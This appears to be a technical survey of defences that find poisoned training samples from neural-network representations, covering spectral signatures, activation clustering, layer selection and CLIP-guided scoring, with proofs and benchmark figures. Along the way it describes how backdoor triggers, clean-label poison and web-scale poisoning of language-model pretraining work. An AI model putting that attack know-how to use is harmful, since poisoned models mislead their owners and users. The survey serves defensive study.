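# Detecting poisoned training samples from their representations: singular vectors, Gram matrices, nearest neighbours and feature decomposition

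## Poisoned samples, backdoors and the trace they leave in a network

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained machine-learning model does something its owner never intended. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The data's owner has no obvious way to tell which samples in a large dataset are bad. Since 2018, researchers have worked on a defence that trains a network on the suspect data, reads out the vector of numbers the network computes for each sample, and removes the samples whose vectors are unusual.

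The usual small example uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who takes pictures of trucks, sets one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour, labels the pictures "deer" and adds them to the real deer images. "Deer" is the target class, the label the attacker wants the network to give any image with that pixel. With 250 poisoned images, the trained network still classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly, and it labelled 89% of test images with the pixel as deer. With 125 poisoned images, the latter figure fell to 63%.

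A network trained on clean data also scores about 92%. An owner who tests the poisoned network on held-out photographs will find nothing wrong, because none of them has the pixel.

### What the attacker and the defender control

Backdoors in neural networks go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. The attacker in that paper also trained the network, as a dishonest contractor might. Work on finding poisoned samples assumes a weaker attacker. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the attacker can see the training data and knows the network's design and the training procedure, but the user trains the network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the attacker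 could be a malicious curator or crowdworker, or anyone who has compromised a data source.

Language models are trained on text from much of the public web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an outsider who leaves text in public comment sections but cannot control which pages a crawler collects or which ones the filters keep. They estimated that an attempt on a given web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus.

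The attacker also needs only a small number of poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, while 100 were not. The backdoor was crude (the trigger made the model produce gibberish), but the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on the amount of clean training text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

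The defender holds the data and trains the model. As Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out in *SCR*, the defender does not know whether there is any poison, how much, what kind, what the trigger looks like, or which class is the target. Researchers differ on whether the defender also has some samples known to be clean. Yang and colleagues allow 30 per class by default. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tried amounts between 1% and 10% of the training set, whereas Chen and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues use none. Clean samples give the defender a reference to compare suspects against. Without them, the defender can only compare suspects with one another and has to assume that most of the samples are clean.

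### Kinds of poison and trigger

A visibly wrong label, such as "deer" on a picture of a truck, gives a defender a useful clue that an image may be poisoned. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. The 300 worst matches, few enough for a person to look through, included about 20 of the 100 poisoned images.

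Clean-label poison removes that clue, because its labels look correct to a person, but it is also harder to make work. Turner and colleagues found that adding a trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. The network can classify such images by their ordinary content, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Attackers have since found ways round this. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker. For instance, people who submit files to a malware database do not choose the labels, which antivirus software assigns. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, rates clean-label poison as far harder to detect than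 mislabelled poison.

A source-agnostic trigger works on inputs of any class, while a source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain original classes. Tang and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that misidentifies one corrupt administrator as the chief executive when he shows the trigger, but does not misidentify anyone else as the chief executive. A sample-specific trigger differs from one input to the next, so the poisoned samples need not share any visible pattern.

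Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied attacks on a single test input, such as a competitor's email that a retailer wants a spam filter to block. The retailer cannot alter the email, so the attack has to work through the training data. One poisoned image was enough when the user retrained only a network's last layer, and about 50 were enough when the user trained the whole network. Most of the methods that follow look for a group of samples with something in common, so they are poorly suited to finding a single poisoned sample. Attackers can also try to make a model perform worse overall, but ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal that.

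### A poisoned class as two groups of vectors

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector of numbers from the previous layer by a table of learned weights, adds a constant to each coordinate and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and an input's representation is its activations at one chosen layer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, each representation had 4,096 coordinates, so each image became a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

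Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the representations of the $n$ samples that carry one label, and let $\mu$ be their mean. Subtracting $\mu$ from each representation centres the set on zero. A direction is a vector $v$ of length one. The inner product $\langle r_i - \mu, v\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is how far sample $i$ lies from the mean along $v$. The average squared distance is the variance along $v$.

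The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance along every direction, since the variance along any $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average product of the $j$-th and $k$-th centred coordinates, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes the table of centred vectors, one per row, and returns perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the vectors vary along it. The direction with the largest singular value is the top singular vector, which is also called the first principal component or the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

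Now suppose that some of the "deer" are trucks with a pixel. The class is a mixture of a large clean group and a small poisoned one, each with its own mean and covariance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned group's share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the two means. Tran and colleagues show that the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

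The first two terms are a weighted average of the spread inside each group. The last term comes from the gap between the groups and adds variance only along the line joining their means. With 500 poisoned samples and 5,000 clean ones, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is about 0.083, so a gap of 10 units adds about 8.3 units of variance. That stands out if the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. But if the real deer images have a variance of 50 along some other direction, such as one that tracks antlers or snow in the background, the top singular vector will point there instead. The exact condition under which SVD finds the gap involves both $\varepsilon$ and the clean spread, and much of the later work tries to remove the effect of the clean spread.

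Measurements on real networks fit this explanation. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored images of planes to the "bird" class, the length of the class's mean vector barely changed, from 78.75 to 78.86, but the largest singular value rose by about a third, from 1,194 to 1,613. The same analysis failed when they applied it directly to the pixels. Photographs of birds vary so much that one altered pixel doesn't stand out, and the network has to amplify the trigger before the analysis can detect it.

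Chen and colleagues reason that clean and poisoned samples get the same label for different reasons, so their activations differ. A real deer is labelled "deer" for features that the network has learned to associate with deer, while a doctored truck gets that label for truck features plus a pixel. Tang and colleagues used traffic signs to test how far the trigger alone drives the result. They poisoned images from a single source class, amounting to 0.5% of the training set. The network then gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class. It also gave that label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes, though it had never seen the trigger on most of those classes. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the network gave the target label to 98.7% of them. In a simple backdoor like this one, the label depends little on the rest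 of the image.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named this idea latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. It is the assumption that, in the representations of a backdoored network, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters, while every other class forms a single cluster. They offer two explanations, which can both be true. The first is that, to make the network classify a truck as "deer", the trigger's signal has to outweigh all the truck features in the image, and a signal that strong sets the poisoned samples apart. The second is that "pixel means deer" is a shortcut unrelated to recognising animals, so the network in effect learns two separate tasks and need not mix their representations.

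Both explanations are informal, and neither shows that poisoned and clean samples must separate. Qi and colleagues saw separation in all six existing attacks they examined, then designed poison that largely lacks it. *FLARE* (2024) reports that no single layer shows it consistently. Latent separability is best treated as a regularity of the simpler attacks, and a defender who relies on it assumes that the attacker did not plan for it.

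### Poison shares and error rates

The poison share $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of all samples that carry the same label. Authors count it in other ways too, and the differences are large enough to mislead. For poisoned images added to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000:

| Poisoned samples divided by | 250 added | 500 added |
|---|---|---|
| all samples with the target label ($\varepsilon$) | 4.8% | 9.1% |
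| clean samples with the target label (Hayase and colleagues) | 5% | 10% |
| the whole training set (Tang and colleagues) | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Tran and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ in the first sense in their theory and in the second in their experiments. Yang and colleagues report the poison as a share of the whole training set and, for clean-label attacks, also as a share of the target class, so the same attack appears as both 1% and 10%. A "1% attack" in one paper can therefore contain more poison than a "5% attack" in another.

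Two rates describe how well a method separates poisoned samples from clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Qi and colleagues call them the elimination rate and the sacrifice rate. Even a false positive rate of 5% means flagging 2,500 of 50,000 clean images, which is ten times the number of poisoned trucks in the example above.

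The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that actually belong to that class. It does not always closely follow the true positive rate. In one set of tests by Qi and colleagues, a method removed 88% of the poison from one attack, but the retrained network still had an attack success rate of 72%. Against another attack, the same method removed only 64% of the poison, and the success rate fell to 1%. The rate can also be above zero without any poisoning. Tran and colleagues found that a network trained on clean data classified 8% of images carrying one trigger as "cat", the trigger's target class.

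Computing the true positive rate or the attack success rate requires knowing where the poison is. Researchers know because they planted it, but a defender with a real dataset has to trust that a method which did well on known attacks will do well on an unknown one.

### The order of work

Later methods mostly follow a procedure that Tran and colleagues set out in 2018. The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset. This network learns any backdoor in the data, so the defender should use it only for detection and not deploy it. The defender then collects the representations of all samples with one label, gives each sample an outlier score based on how much it differs from the rest of its group, and removes the samples that score above a chosen cut-off. Some methods repeat this for every label, while others first try to identify the target class. Finally, the defender trains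 a new network from random initial weights on the remaining data.

The last step is to check the result. Researchers can compare the method with random removal of the same number of samples from each class. When Yang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after retraining was 94% with random removal and 0.5% with their method. A defender who does not know the trigger can at least test the new network's accuracy on clean data and inspect the samples the method removed. Chen and colleagues inspected a suspicious cluster of images labelled "speed limit" by tiling them into one picture, which showed stop signs with Post-it notes stuck on.

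## Choosing the model and the layer that supply the representations

Before scoring any samples, a defender has to choose a network to compute the representations and a layer to read them from. These choices can determine whether detection works. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) raised an existing detector's true positive rate from 0.3% to 96% by moving it to a different layer of the same network.

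### Raw pixels and learned features

Tran and colleagues tried the simplest option, looking for outliers among the raw images, and it failed. The signal was too weak even when they turned off data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training images and so moves the trigger around. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a one-pixel trigger changes at most three of them.

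The same method worked on many of the later layers of a ResNet, a type of image network built from blocks called residual units. Tran and colleagues used a ResNet with 15 units and reported results for the second-to-last one, because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. A defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer this way.

### Networks trained on the suspect data

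A network trained on the suspect data learns the trigger because the trigger predicts the label. Its later layers amplify the trigger, even when it is tiny and the labels look correct. Detection therefore depends on the network learning the backdoor well. In runs with 250 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues missed 57 when the backdoor succeeded 74% of the time, and none when a different backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time.

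How much of the network the defender trains also matters. Many people now freeze the weights of a ready-made encoder (a network that turns inputs into vectors) and train only a small classifier, or head, on top. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, tested older detection methods in this setting. They trained a three-layer head on top of a clean encoder, using CIFAR-10 with 20% of the target class poisoned. One attack used a small patch as its trigger, and the other blended a faint pattern into the whole image.

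| Method | Patch: poison found | Patch: clean flagged | Blended: poison found | Blended: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' activation clustering | 71.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures | 49.8% | 37.2% | 64.5% | 36.8% |
| Hayase and colleagues' SPECTRE | 22.2% | 37.9% | 29.4% | 37.7% |

SPECTRE did worse than random selection, since it flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones. Yet both backdoors worked, with success rates of 92% and 89%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the head only transforms vectors that the frozen encoder has already fixed, so it has little room to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. When they trained the whole network instead, a two-dimensional plot of the vectors showed a clear boundary again. A plot is weaker evidence than a detection rate, but it suggests that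 a defender who plans to deploy a frozen encoder should train a complete network just for detection, if they have the resources.

### Encoders trained on other data

An encoder trained on unrelated data has normally never learned the trigger, so it represents a truck with one altered pixel much like any other truck. If that image is labelled "deer", the defender can detect the mismatch by comparing the label with the encoder's own prediction or with the labels of neighbouring samples. This does little against clean-label poison, where the label fits the image. The defender needs a network that has learned the trigger to detect that kind of poison.

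Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use both kinds of model. Their outside model is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. For each training sample $x$ with label $y$, they compute

$$S(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to the sample's own label. They compute this score once with CLIP and once with a network trained on the suspect data for five epochs (passes through the data). A high CLIP score means that the label does not fit the image. A very low score from the suspect-trained network means that it learned the label unusually easily, which is typical of clean-label poison with a strong trigger. These scores come from the models' outputs rather than their hidden vectors,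 but they show which model exposes which kind of poison.

By default, Xu and colleagues flag the 10% of samples with the highest CLIP scores and the 10% with the lowest scores from the network trained on the suspect data. Together these make up between 10% and 20% of the dataset, however much poison it contains. They then fine-tune the network to unlearn the flagged labels, using CLIP's predictions as a guide, rather than just deleting the samples. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. This result is for the whole defence, so it does not measure how accurately the scores identify poisoned samples. The clean-label attacks also used a poisoning rate of 50%, far more than many attackers could manage.

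The outside model's representations have to carry some information about the task. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The defence failed there against one attack with mislabelled poison, which still succeeded 100% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%, the defence still worked when Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy fell to 7.5%. A defender should therefore compare the outside model's accuracy with chance before relying on it.

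An outside encoder may also have a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that datasets collected from the web contain unintentional backdoors and that popular open-source models have learned them. Xu and colleagues tested the worst case, in which CLIP had the same trigger and target class as the suspect data. The attack success rate after their defence was still only 0.1%, because the network trained on the suspect data exposed the poisoned samples. However, they tried only one simple patch trigger, and a defender who used CLIP alone would not have had that second network as a check.

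Other work uses a pretrained encoder to screen data before training on it. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) feeds vectors from ImageBind, a public encoder for several kinds of data, into an ordinary classifier that separates clean images from poisoned ones. Of the 20 versions tested on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack, support vector machines did best. This approach takes little compute, but the classifier needs examples of poison to learn from, so an attack unlike those examples could get past it. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that methods that look for unusual vectors from pretrained encoders have a related weakness: they are very sensitive to how well the defender's reference data match the encoder's training data.

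### Finding the layer where the gap is largest

Detectors have usually used representations from the layer just before a network's final, fully connected layers. Jebreel and colleagues tested whether this layer is the best choice by comparing poisoned inputs with clean inputs of the target class at every layer. They measured cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way.

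In the second half of the network, clean samples start to move towards the typical direction of their class. Poisoned samples lag behind because the trigger has not yet taken effect. Once it does, they also move towards the target class, and the gap between the two groups shrinks. The gap is therefore largest at some layer in between, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. It may have almost closed by the layer that detectors usually use.

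A defender can estimate where the critical layer is without having any poison, as long as they have some clean samples of each class. The procedure for a class $t$ is:

1. Compute the mean vector $c^l$ of the clean samples at each layer $l$ in the second half of the network.
2. Measure each clean sample's cosine similarity to $c^l$, and average these similarities at each layer.
3. Find the layer $k$ where this average rises most from the layer before. This is the layer that does most to assign clean samples to their class, and the critical layer is usually $k$ or one of the two layers before it.
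4. For any input $x$ that the network assigns to class $t$, with representation $r^l(x)$ at layer $l$, add up the similarities at those three layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l=k-2}^{k} \cos\big(r^l(x),\, c^l\big).$$

5. Flag $x$ if $s(x)$ is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for the clean samples.

Jebreel and colleagues ran this test against six attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clean samples, it detected 98.1% of poisoned inputs on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it detected all poisoned inputs but flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Cosine similarity worked better than ordinary distance. At a cut-off of two standard deviations, it detected 99.8% of poisoned inputs from one sample-specific attack, against 70.8% for distance, with slightly fewer false positives. The amount of poison in the training data hardly mattered, since the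 test compares each input with clean samples and works even if the poisoned ones do not form a separate group.

Other detectors also improved at the new layers. On traffic signs with a patch trigger, the true positive rate of Chen and colleagues' activation clustering rose from 0.3% to 96.3%, and that of Tang and colleagues' detector rose from 46% to 86%. High detection rates can be limited to a narrow range of layers. Against WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the image, the true positive rate on a CIFAR-10 network was 69% at layer 7, 98% at layer 8, 60% at layer 9 and 0% at layer 10. Adding up three layers gave 91%, which is lower than the best single layer but doesn't require the defender to know which layer is best.

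The rule has exceptions, such as WaNet on traffic signs, where the largest gap lay outside the three chosen layers, although the test still caught all the poison. Jebreel and colleagues designed the test to screen inputs to a trained model. A network fits its training samples more closely than new inputs, so anyone who uses the test to clean a training set should check that the cut-off still works on those samples.

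### Combining layers when every class is a target

The attacks described so far have one target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, and the wrong label depends on the original class. For example, the model might classify trucks with the trigger as planes, and planes with the trigger as cars. In an untargeted attack, the trigger only has to make the model give some wrong answer.

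*FLARE* attributes the weakness of earlier methods against these attacks to their implicit assumption that the link between trigger and target label is easier to learn than the ordinary features of a class. With one target class, a network can learn "pixel means deer" and ignore the rest of the picture. In an all-to-all attack, it has to recognise both the trigger and the image's original class, because the trigger alone does not determine the label. The poisoned samples then keep much of their ordinary class information, and the final hidden layer may no longer separate them from clean samples. Each class also contains less poison. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 and divides them equally among the ten classes, the poison share $\varepsilon$ in each class is about 1%, compared with 9.1% if they all go into one class.

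The layer that best separates poisoned samples from clean ones varies between attacks, so FLARE uses all the hidden layers. It combines abnormal activations from every layer into one vector per sample. It then splits the entire dataset, rather than each class separately, into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned. A cluster is stable if it stays together when the clustering algorithm requires its members to be closer to one another. The idea is that poisoned samples form a tight group because they share a trigger, while clean samples vary more.

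If every layer is used, the data may split by class rather than into poisoned and clean samples, because the last layers separate the ordinary classes so strongly. FLARE therefore searches for a subset of layers in which the data divide cleanly in two. It does not depend on one particular layer, but the poisoned samples must still form a compact group somewhere in the network. The evaluation covered 22 attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted ones.

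### Layers in transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. Many vision transformers also have a summary token, which the model predicts from. With these models, the defender has to choose which tokens to use as well as which layer.

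In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied where known triggers appear in the model. At each layer, they averaged the difference between each image's vectors with and without the trigger. They then added this average to the vectors of clean images to see whether the model would switch to the target class. Across 33 backdoored models, this worked for an average of 94% of images when they added it to all the tokens, but 68% when they added it only to the summary token.

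With fixed triggers such as a patch, changing all the tokens worked from the earliest layers. Changing only the summary token had almost no effect there, then became effective within two or three layers. The depth of this change depended on the attack. For one sample-specific trigger it was around layer 5 or 6 of 12, and the pattern was similar across three datasets. A defender who reads only the summary token in an early layer will therefore probably miss the trigger, even though the patch tokens already contain it.

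Other studies disagree on the best depth. *InverTune* (2025) scored the impact of all 12 blocks in a CLIP vision transformer, and only the fourth and fifth stood out. *DetectViT* (2026) found that its signal tended to peak in deeper layers across four attacks. *TCAP* (2026), which looks for poison in the data used to fine-tune models that handle both images and text, did markedly worse without its restriction to deeper layers. For similar models, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) worked best in the middle and late layers that combine image and text, and better still when it pooled several layers. The last three methods measure attention, the weight the model gives each token, so their best layers may not suit a method that uses activations. A defender is therefore safer comparing several layers on clean samples, or combining them, than copying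 a layer number from another paper.

### What to record

Layer numbers are ambiguous even within one type of network. Jebreel and colleagues count most convolutional blocks as one layer each, so their 18-layer ResNet has ten layers, while InverTune numbers blocks from zero, so its block "3" is the fourth. It is better to record the layer's name in the code, whether the vector comes from before or after the non-linear function, and how the activations were turned into one vector per sample, for instance by averaging each activation map or joining all the tokens.

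To reproduce the network, another person needs the architecture, the exact release of any pretrained weights, which weights the defender trained, the dataset version, the augmentation, the number of epochs and the random seed. The number of epochs affects the scores as well as the accuracy. Xu and colleagues take their scores after five epochs, long before training ends.

The defender should record how they chose the layer, how many clean samples they used, and where those samples came from. If they chose the layer because using it removed the most planted poison, as Tran and colleagues did, the detection rate they measured there is probably higher than it will be on poison they did not plant themselves.

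## Scoring samples along the direction of greatest variation

Tran and colleagues' 2018 method looks for poisoned samples along a single direction in each class. They call the trace it detects a spectral signature, after the spectrum (the set of singular values) of the representations. Later methods improve on it, but it is still a common baseline. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, chose the 2018 version over stronger variants for that reason, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of source code.

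### The algorithm

The defender starts with a network trained on the suspect data, a chosen layer and a guessed upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. For each label, and before retraining, the defender does the following:

1. Collect the representations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of all samples with that label.
2. Compute their mean $\mu$ and subtract it from each one.
3. Put the centred vectors in a table, one per row, and compute its top singular vector $v$.
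4. Give each sample the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \langle r_i - \mu,\, v\rangle^2 .$$

5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the guessed number.

The score must use the squared projection because $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid solutions to step 3, which makes the projection's sign arbitrary. A sample therefore scores highly if it lies far from the mean in either direction along $v$, so clean samples at the opposite extreme from the poison also get high scores.

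Tran and colleagues scored the same representations in two simpler ways, by the length of each vector and by its projection onto a random direction. With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the two groups overlapped heavily on both scores and separated clearly only along the top singular vector.

### Where the score comes from

The score comes from robust statistics, which studies how to make good estimates from partly corrupted data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), which Jerry Li co-wrote before the work on backdoors, describes a filter for estimating the mean of a set of points. If the variance of the points is below a threshold in every direction, the filter returns their ordinary mean. Otherwise it projects the points onto the direction of largest variance, discards those that lie too far out, and starts again.

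*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains why this removes mostly outliers. A small share of outliers can greatly raise the variance along a direction only by lying far from the mean. That direction then has more extreme points than clean data would produce, and most of the extra ones are outliers.

The 2018 algorithm runs once per class and removes the same number of samples from every class, including clean classes, without using a threshold. The original filter can use a threshold because it makes an assumption about how much clean points vary. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a network's representations of a class such as deer should vary, so a large top singular value does not by itself show that the class contains poison.

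*Sever* (2018) applies the same squared projection to gradients, the vectors that describe how each training sample would change the model's parameters. It is meant to detect outliers that distort what the model learns overall. Tran and colleagues tried similar methods against backdoors and found that they did not reliably detect the poison. This is probably because a backdoored network already fits its poisoned samples well, so their gradients are small and get low scores.

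### Why the top direction turns towards the poison

As before, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of a class that is poisoned and $\Delta$ is the difference between the clean and poisoned means. The mean of the whole class is a weighted average of these two means, so it lies on the line between them, $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ from the poisoned mean.

A sample's distance from the class mean has two parts: its offset from the mean of its own group, and that group's offset from the class mean. In the covariance matrix, the first part gives the spread within each group. The second part gives

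$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\Delta\Delta^\top = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The products of the two parts average to zero, so the covariance matrix of the whole class is this term plus the weighted average of the two groups' covariance matrices. Along any direction $u$, the gap $\Delta$ between the means therefore adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle u,\Delta\rangle^2$, which is greatest when $u$ points along $\Delta$. Since $v$ is the direction with the most total variance, a large enough gap turns $v$ towards $\Delta$.

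The poisoned samples then score higher because they are the minority. With 500 poisoned samples, 5,000 clean ones and a gap of 10 units, the clean group is centred 0.9 units from the class mean and the poisoned group 9.1 units, so the squared distances are about 0.8 and 83.

### How large the gap has to be

Tran and colleagues define two groups as $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if some cut-off $t$ satisfies both

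$$\Pr_{x \sim \text{clean}}\big[\,|\langle x-\mu, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x \sim \text{poisoned}}\big[\,|\langle x-\mu, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon .$$

So less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lie beyond the cut-off, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples lie within it. This still allows many clean samples to score higher than the poisoned ones. With 500 poisoned and 5,000 clean samples, up to 454 clean samples could lie beyond the cut-off, and in the worst case they could all outscore every poisoned sample. To be certain of removing at least 455 poisoned samples, the defender would then have to remove about 900 samples.

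Now suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues show that the groups are separable if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

The proof first shows that $v$ must point largely along the gap. The variance along the gap is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, and the variance along $v$ is at least as large, because no direction has more. But the variance along $v$ consists of the spread within the groups, which is at most $\sigma^2$, and the contribution of the gap. Therefore

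$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 .$$

If the condition holds, $\sigma^2$ is at most $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|^2/6$. Substituting this and using $\varepsilon < 1/2$ gives

$$\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

Write $g$ for $|\langle v,\Delta\rangle|$, the distance between the two means along $v$. It is at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

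The rest of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance: at most a share $1/k^2$ of it lies more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean. With $k = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of each group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from that group's mean along $v$. Set the cut-off at $t = \varepsilon g + \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The clean mean is $\varepsilon g$ from the class mean, so a clean sample beyond the cut-off must be more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the clean mean, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ are. A poisoned sample within the cut-off must be at least

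$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,g - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

from the poisoned mean. For small $\varepsilon$ this is again about $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or more, so few poisoned samples can be there.

The published proof leaves out the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. With it included, the constant 6 is large enough for poison shares up to about 5%, but higher shares need a larger constant. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them, so the omission matters little for small shares.

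### Classes that are half poison

The factor matters more as the poison share approaches one half, where the factor falls to zero. The class mean is then midway between the two groups, so both get the same typical score however far apart they are.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tamang added a small white square to 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images and relabelled them as one target class, which became about 9%, 33% or 50% poisoned. Tamang measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample ranks above a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545 as the poisoned share rose, although the backdoor worked more than 91% of the time in every case.

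The first two figures understate how well the method worked. Tamang ranked each image within its own class and then pooled the classes, so the highest-ranked images in the nine clean classes tied with the poison. Even perfect detection within the target class would therefore score only about 0.96 at 9% poison, 0.85 at 33% and 0.78 at 50%. The method came close to the first two limits but fell far short of the third. Tamang does not explain the drop at 50%, but the position of the class mean would account for it.

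In a similar test on chest X-rays, the poison made up at most 28% of the target class, and all three results were within 0.01 of the limit. Few attackers need to poison half a class, so a small share of poison is the more common difficulty.

### What the condition means in practice

The condition becomes much harder to meet as the poison share falls. The two means have to be about $11\sigma$ apart at a share of 5%, about $24\sigma$ at 1%, and about $77\sigma$ at 0.1%, or five poisoned images among 5,000. A smaller group adds less variance, so it has to lie further out to have the same effect on $v$.

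These figures also assume that the defender knows the exact mean and covariance of the mixture. Tran and colleagues prove a second version for finite samples, which requires a gap of $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 10\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, a poison share below one quarter, and a number of samples $n$ that grows in proportion to $d\log n/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and a poison share of 9.1%, $d/\varepsilon$ alone is about 45,000, while a CIFAR-10 class with 500 added images has only 5,500 images. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the paper's experiments, though it helps explain them.

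Tran and colleagues measured the representations of two poisoned classes. They report these singular values for the centred vectors, with and without the poison:

| Class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the value that was largest before poisoning becomes the second largest, almost unchanged, and the old second value becomes the third. The poison has added one new direction with the largest value and changed the clean directions little.

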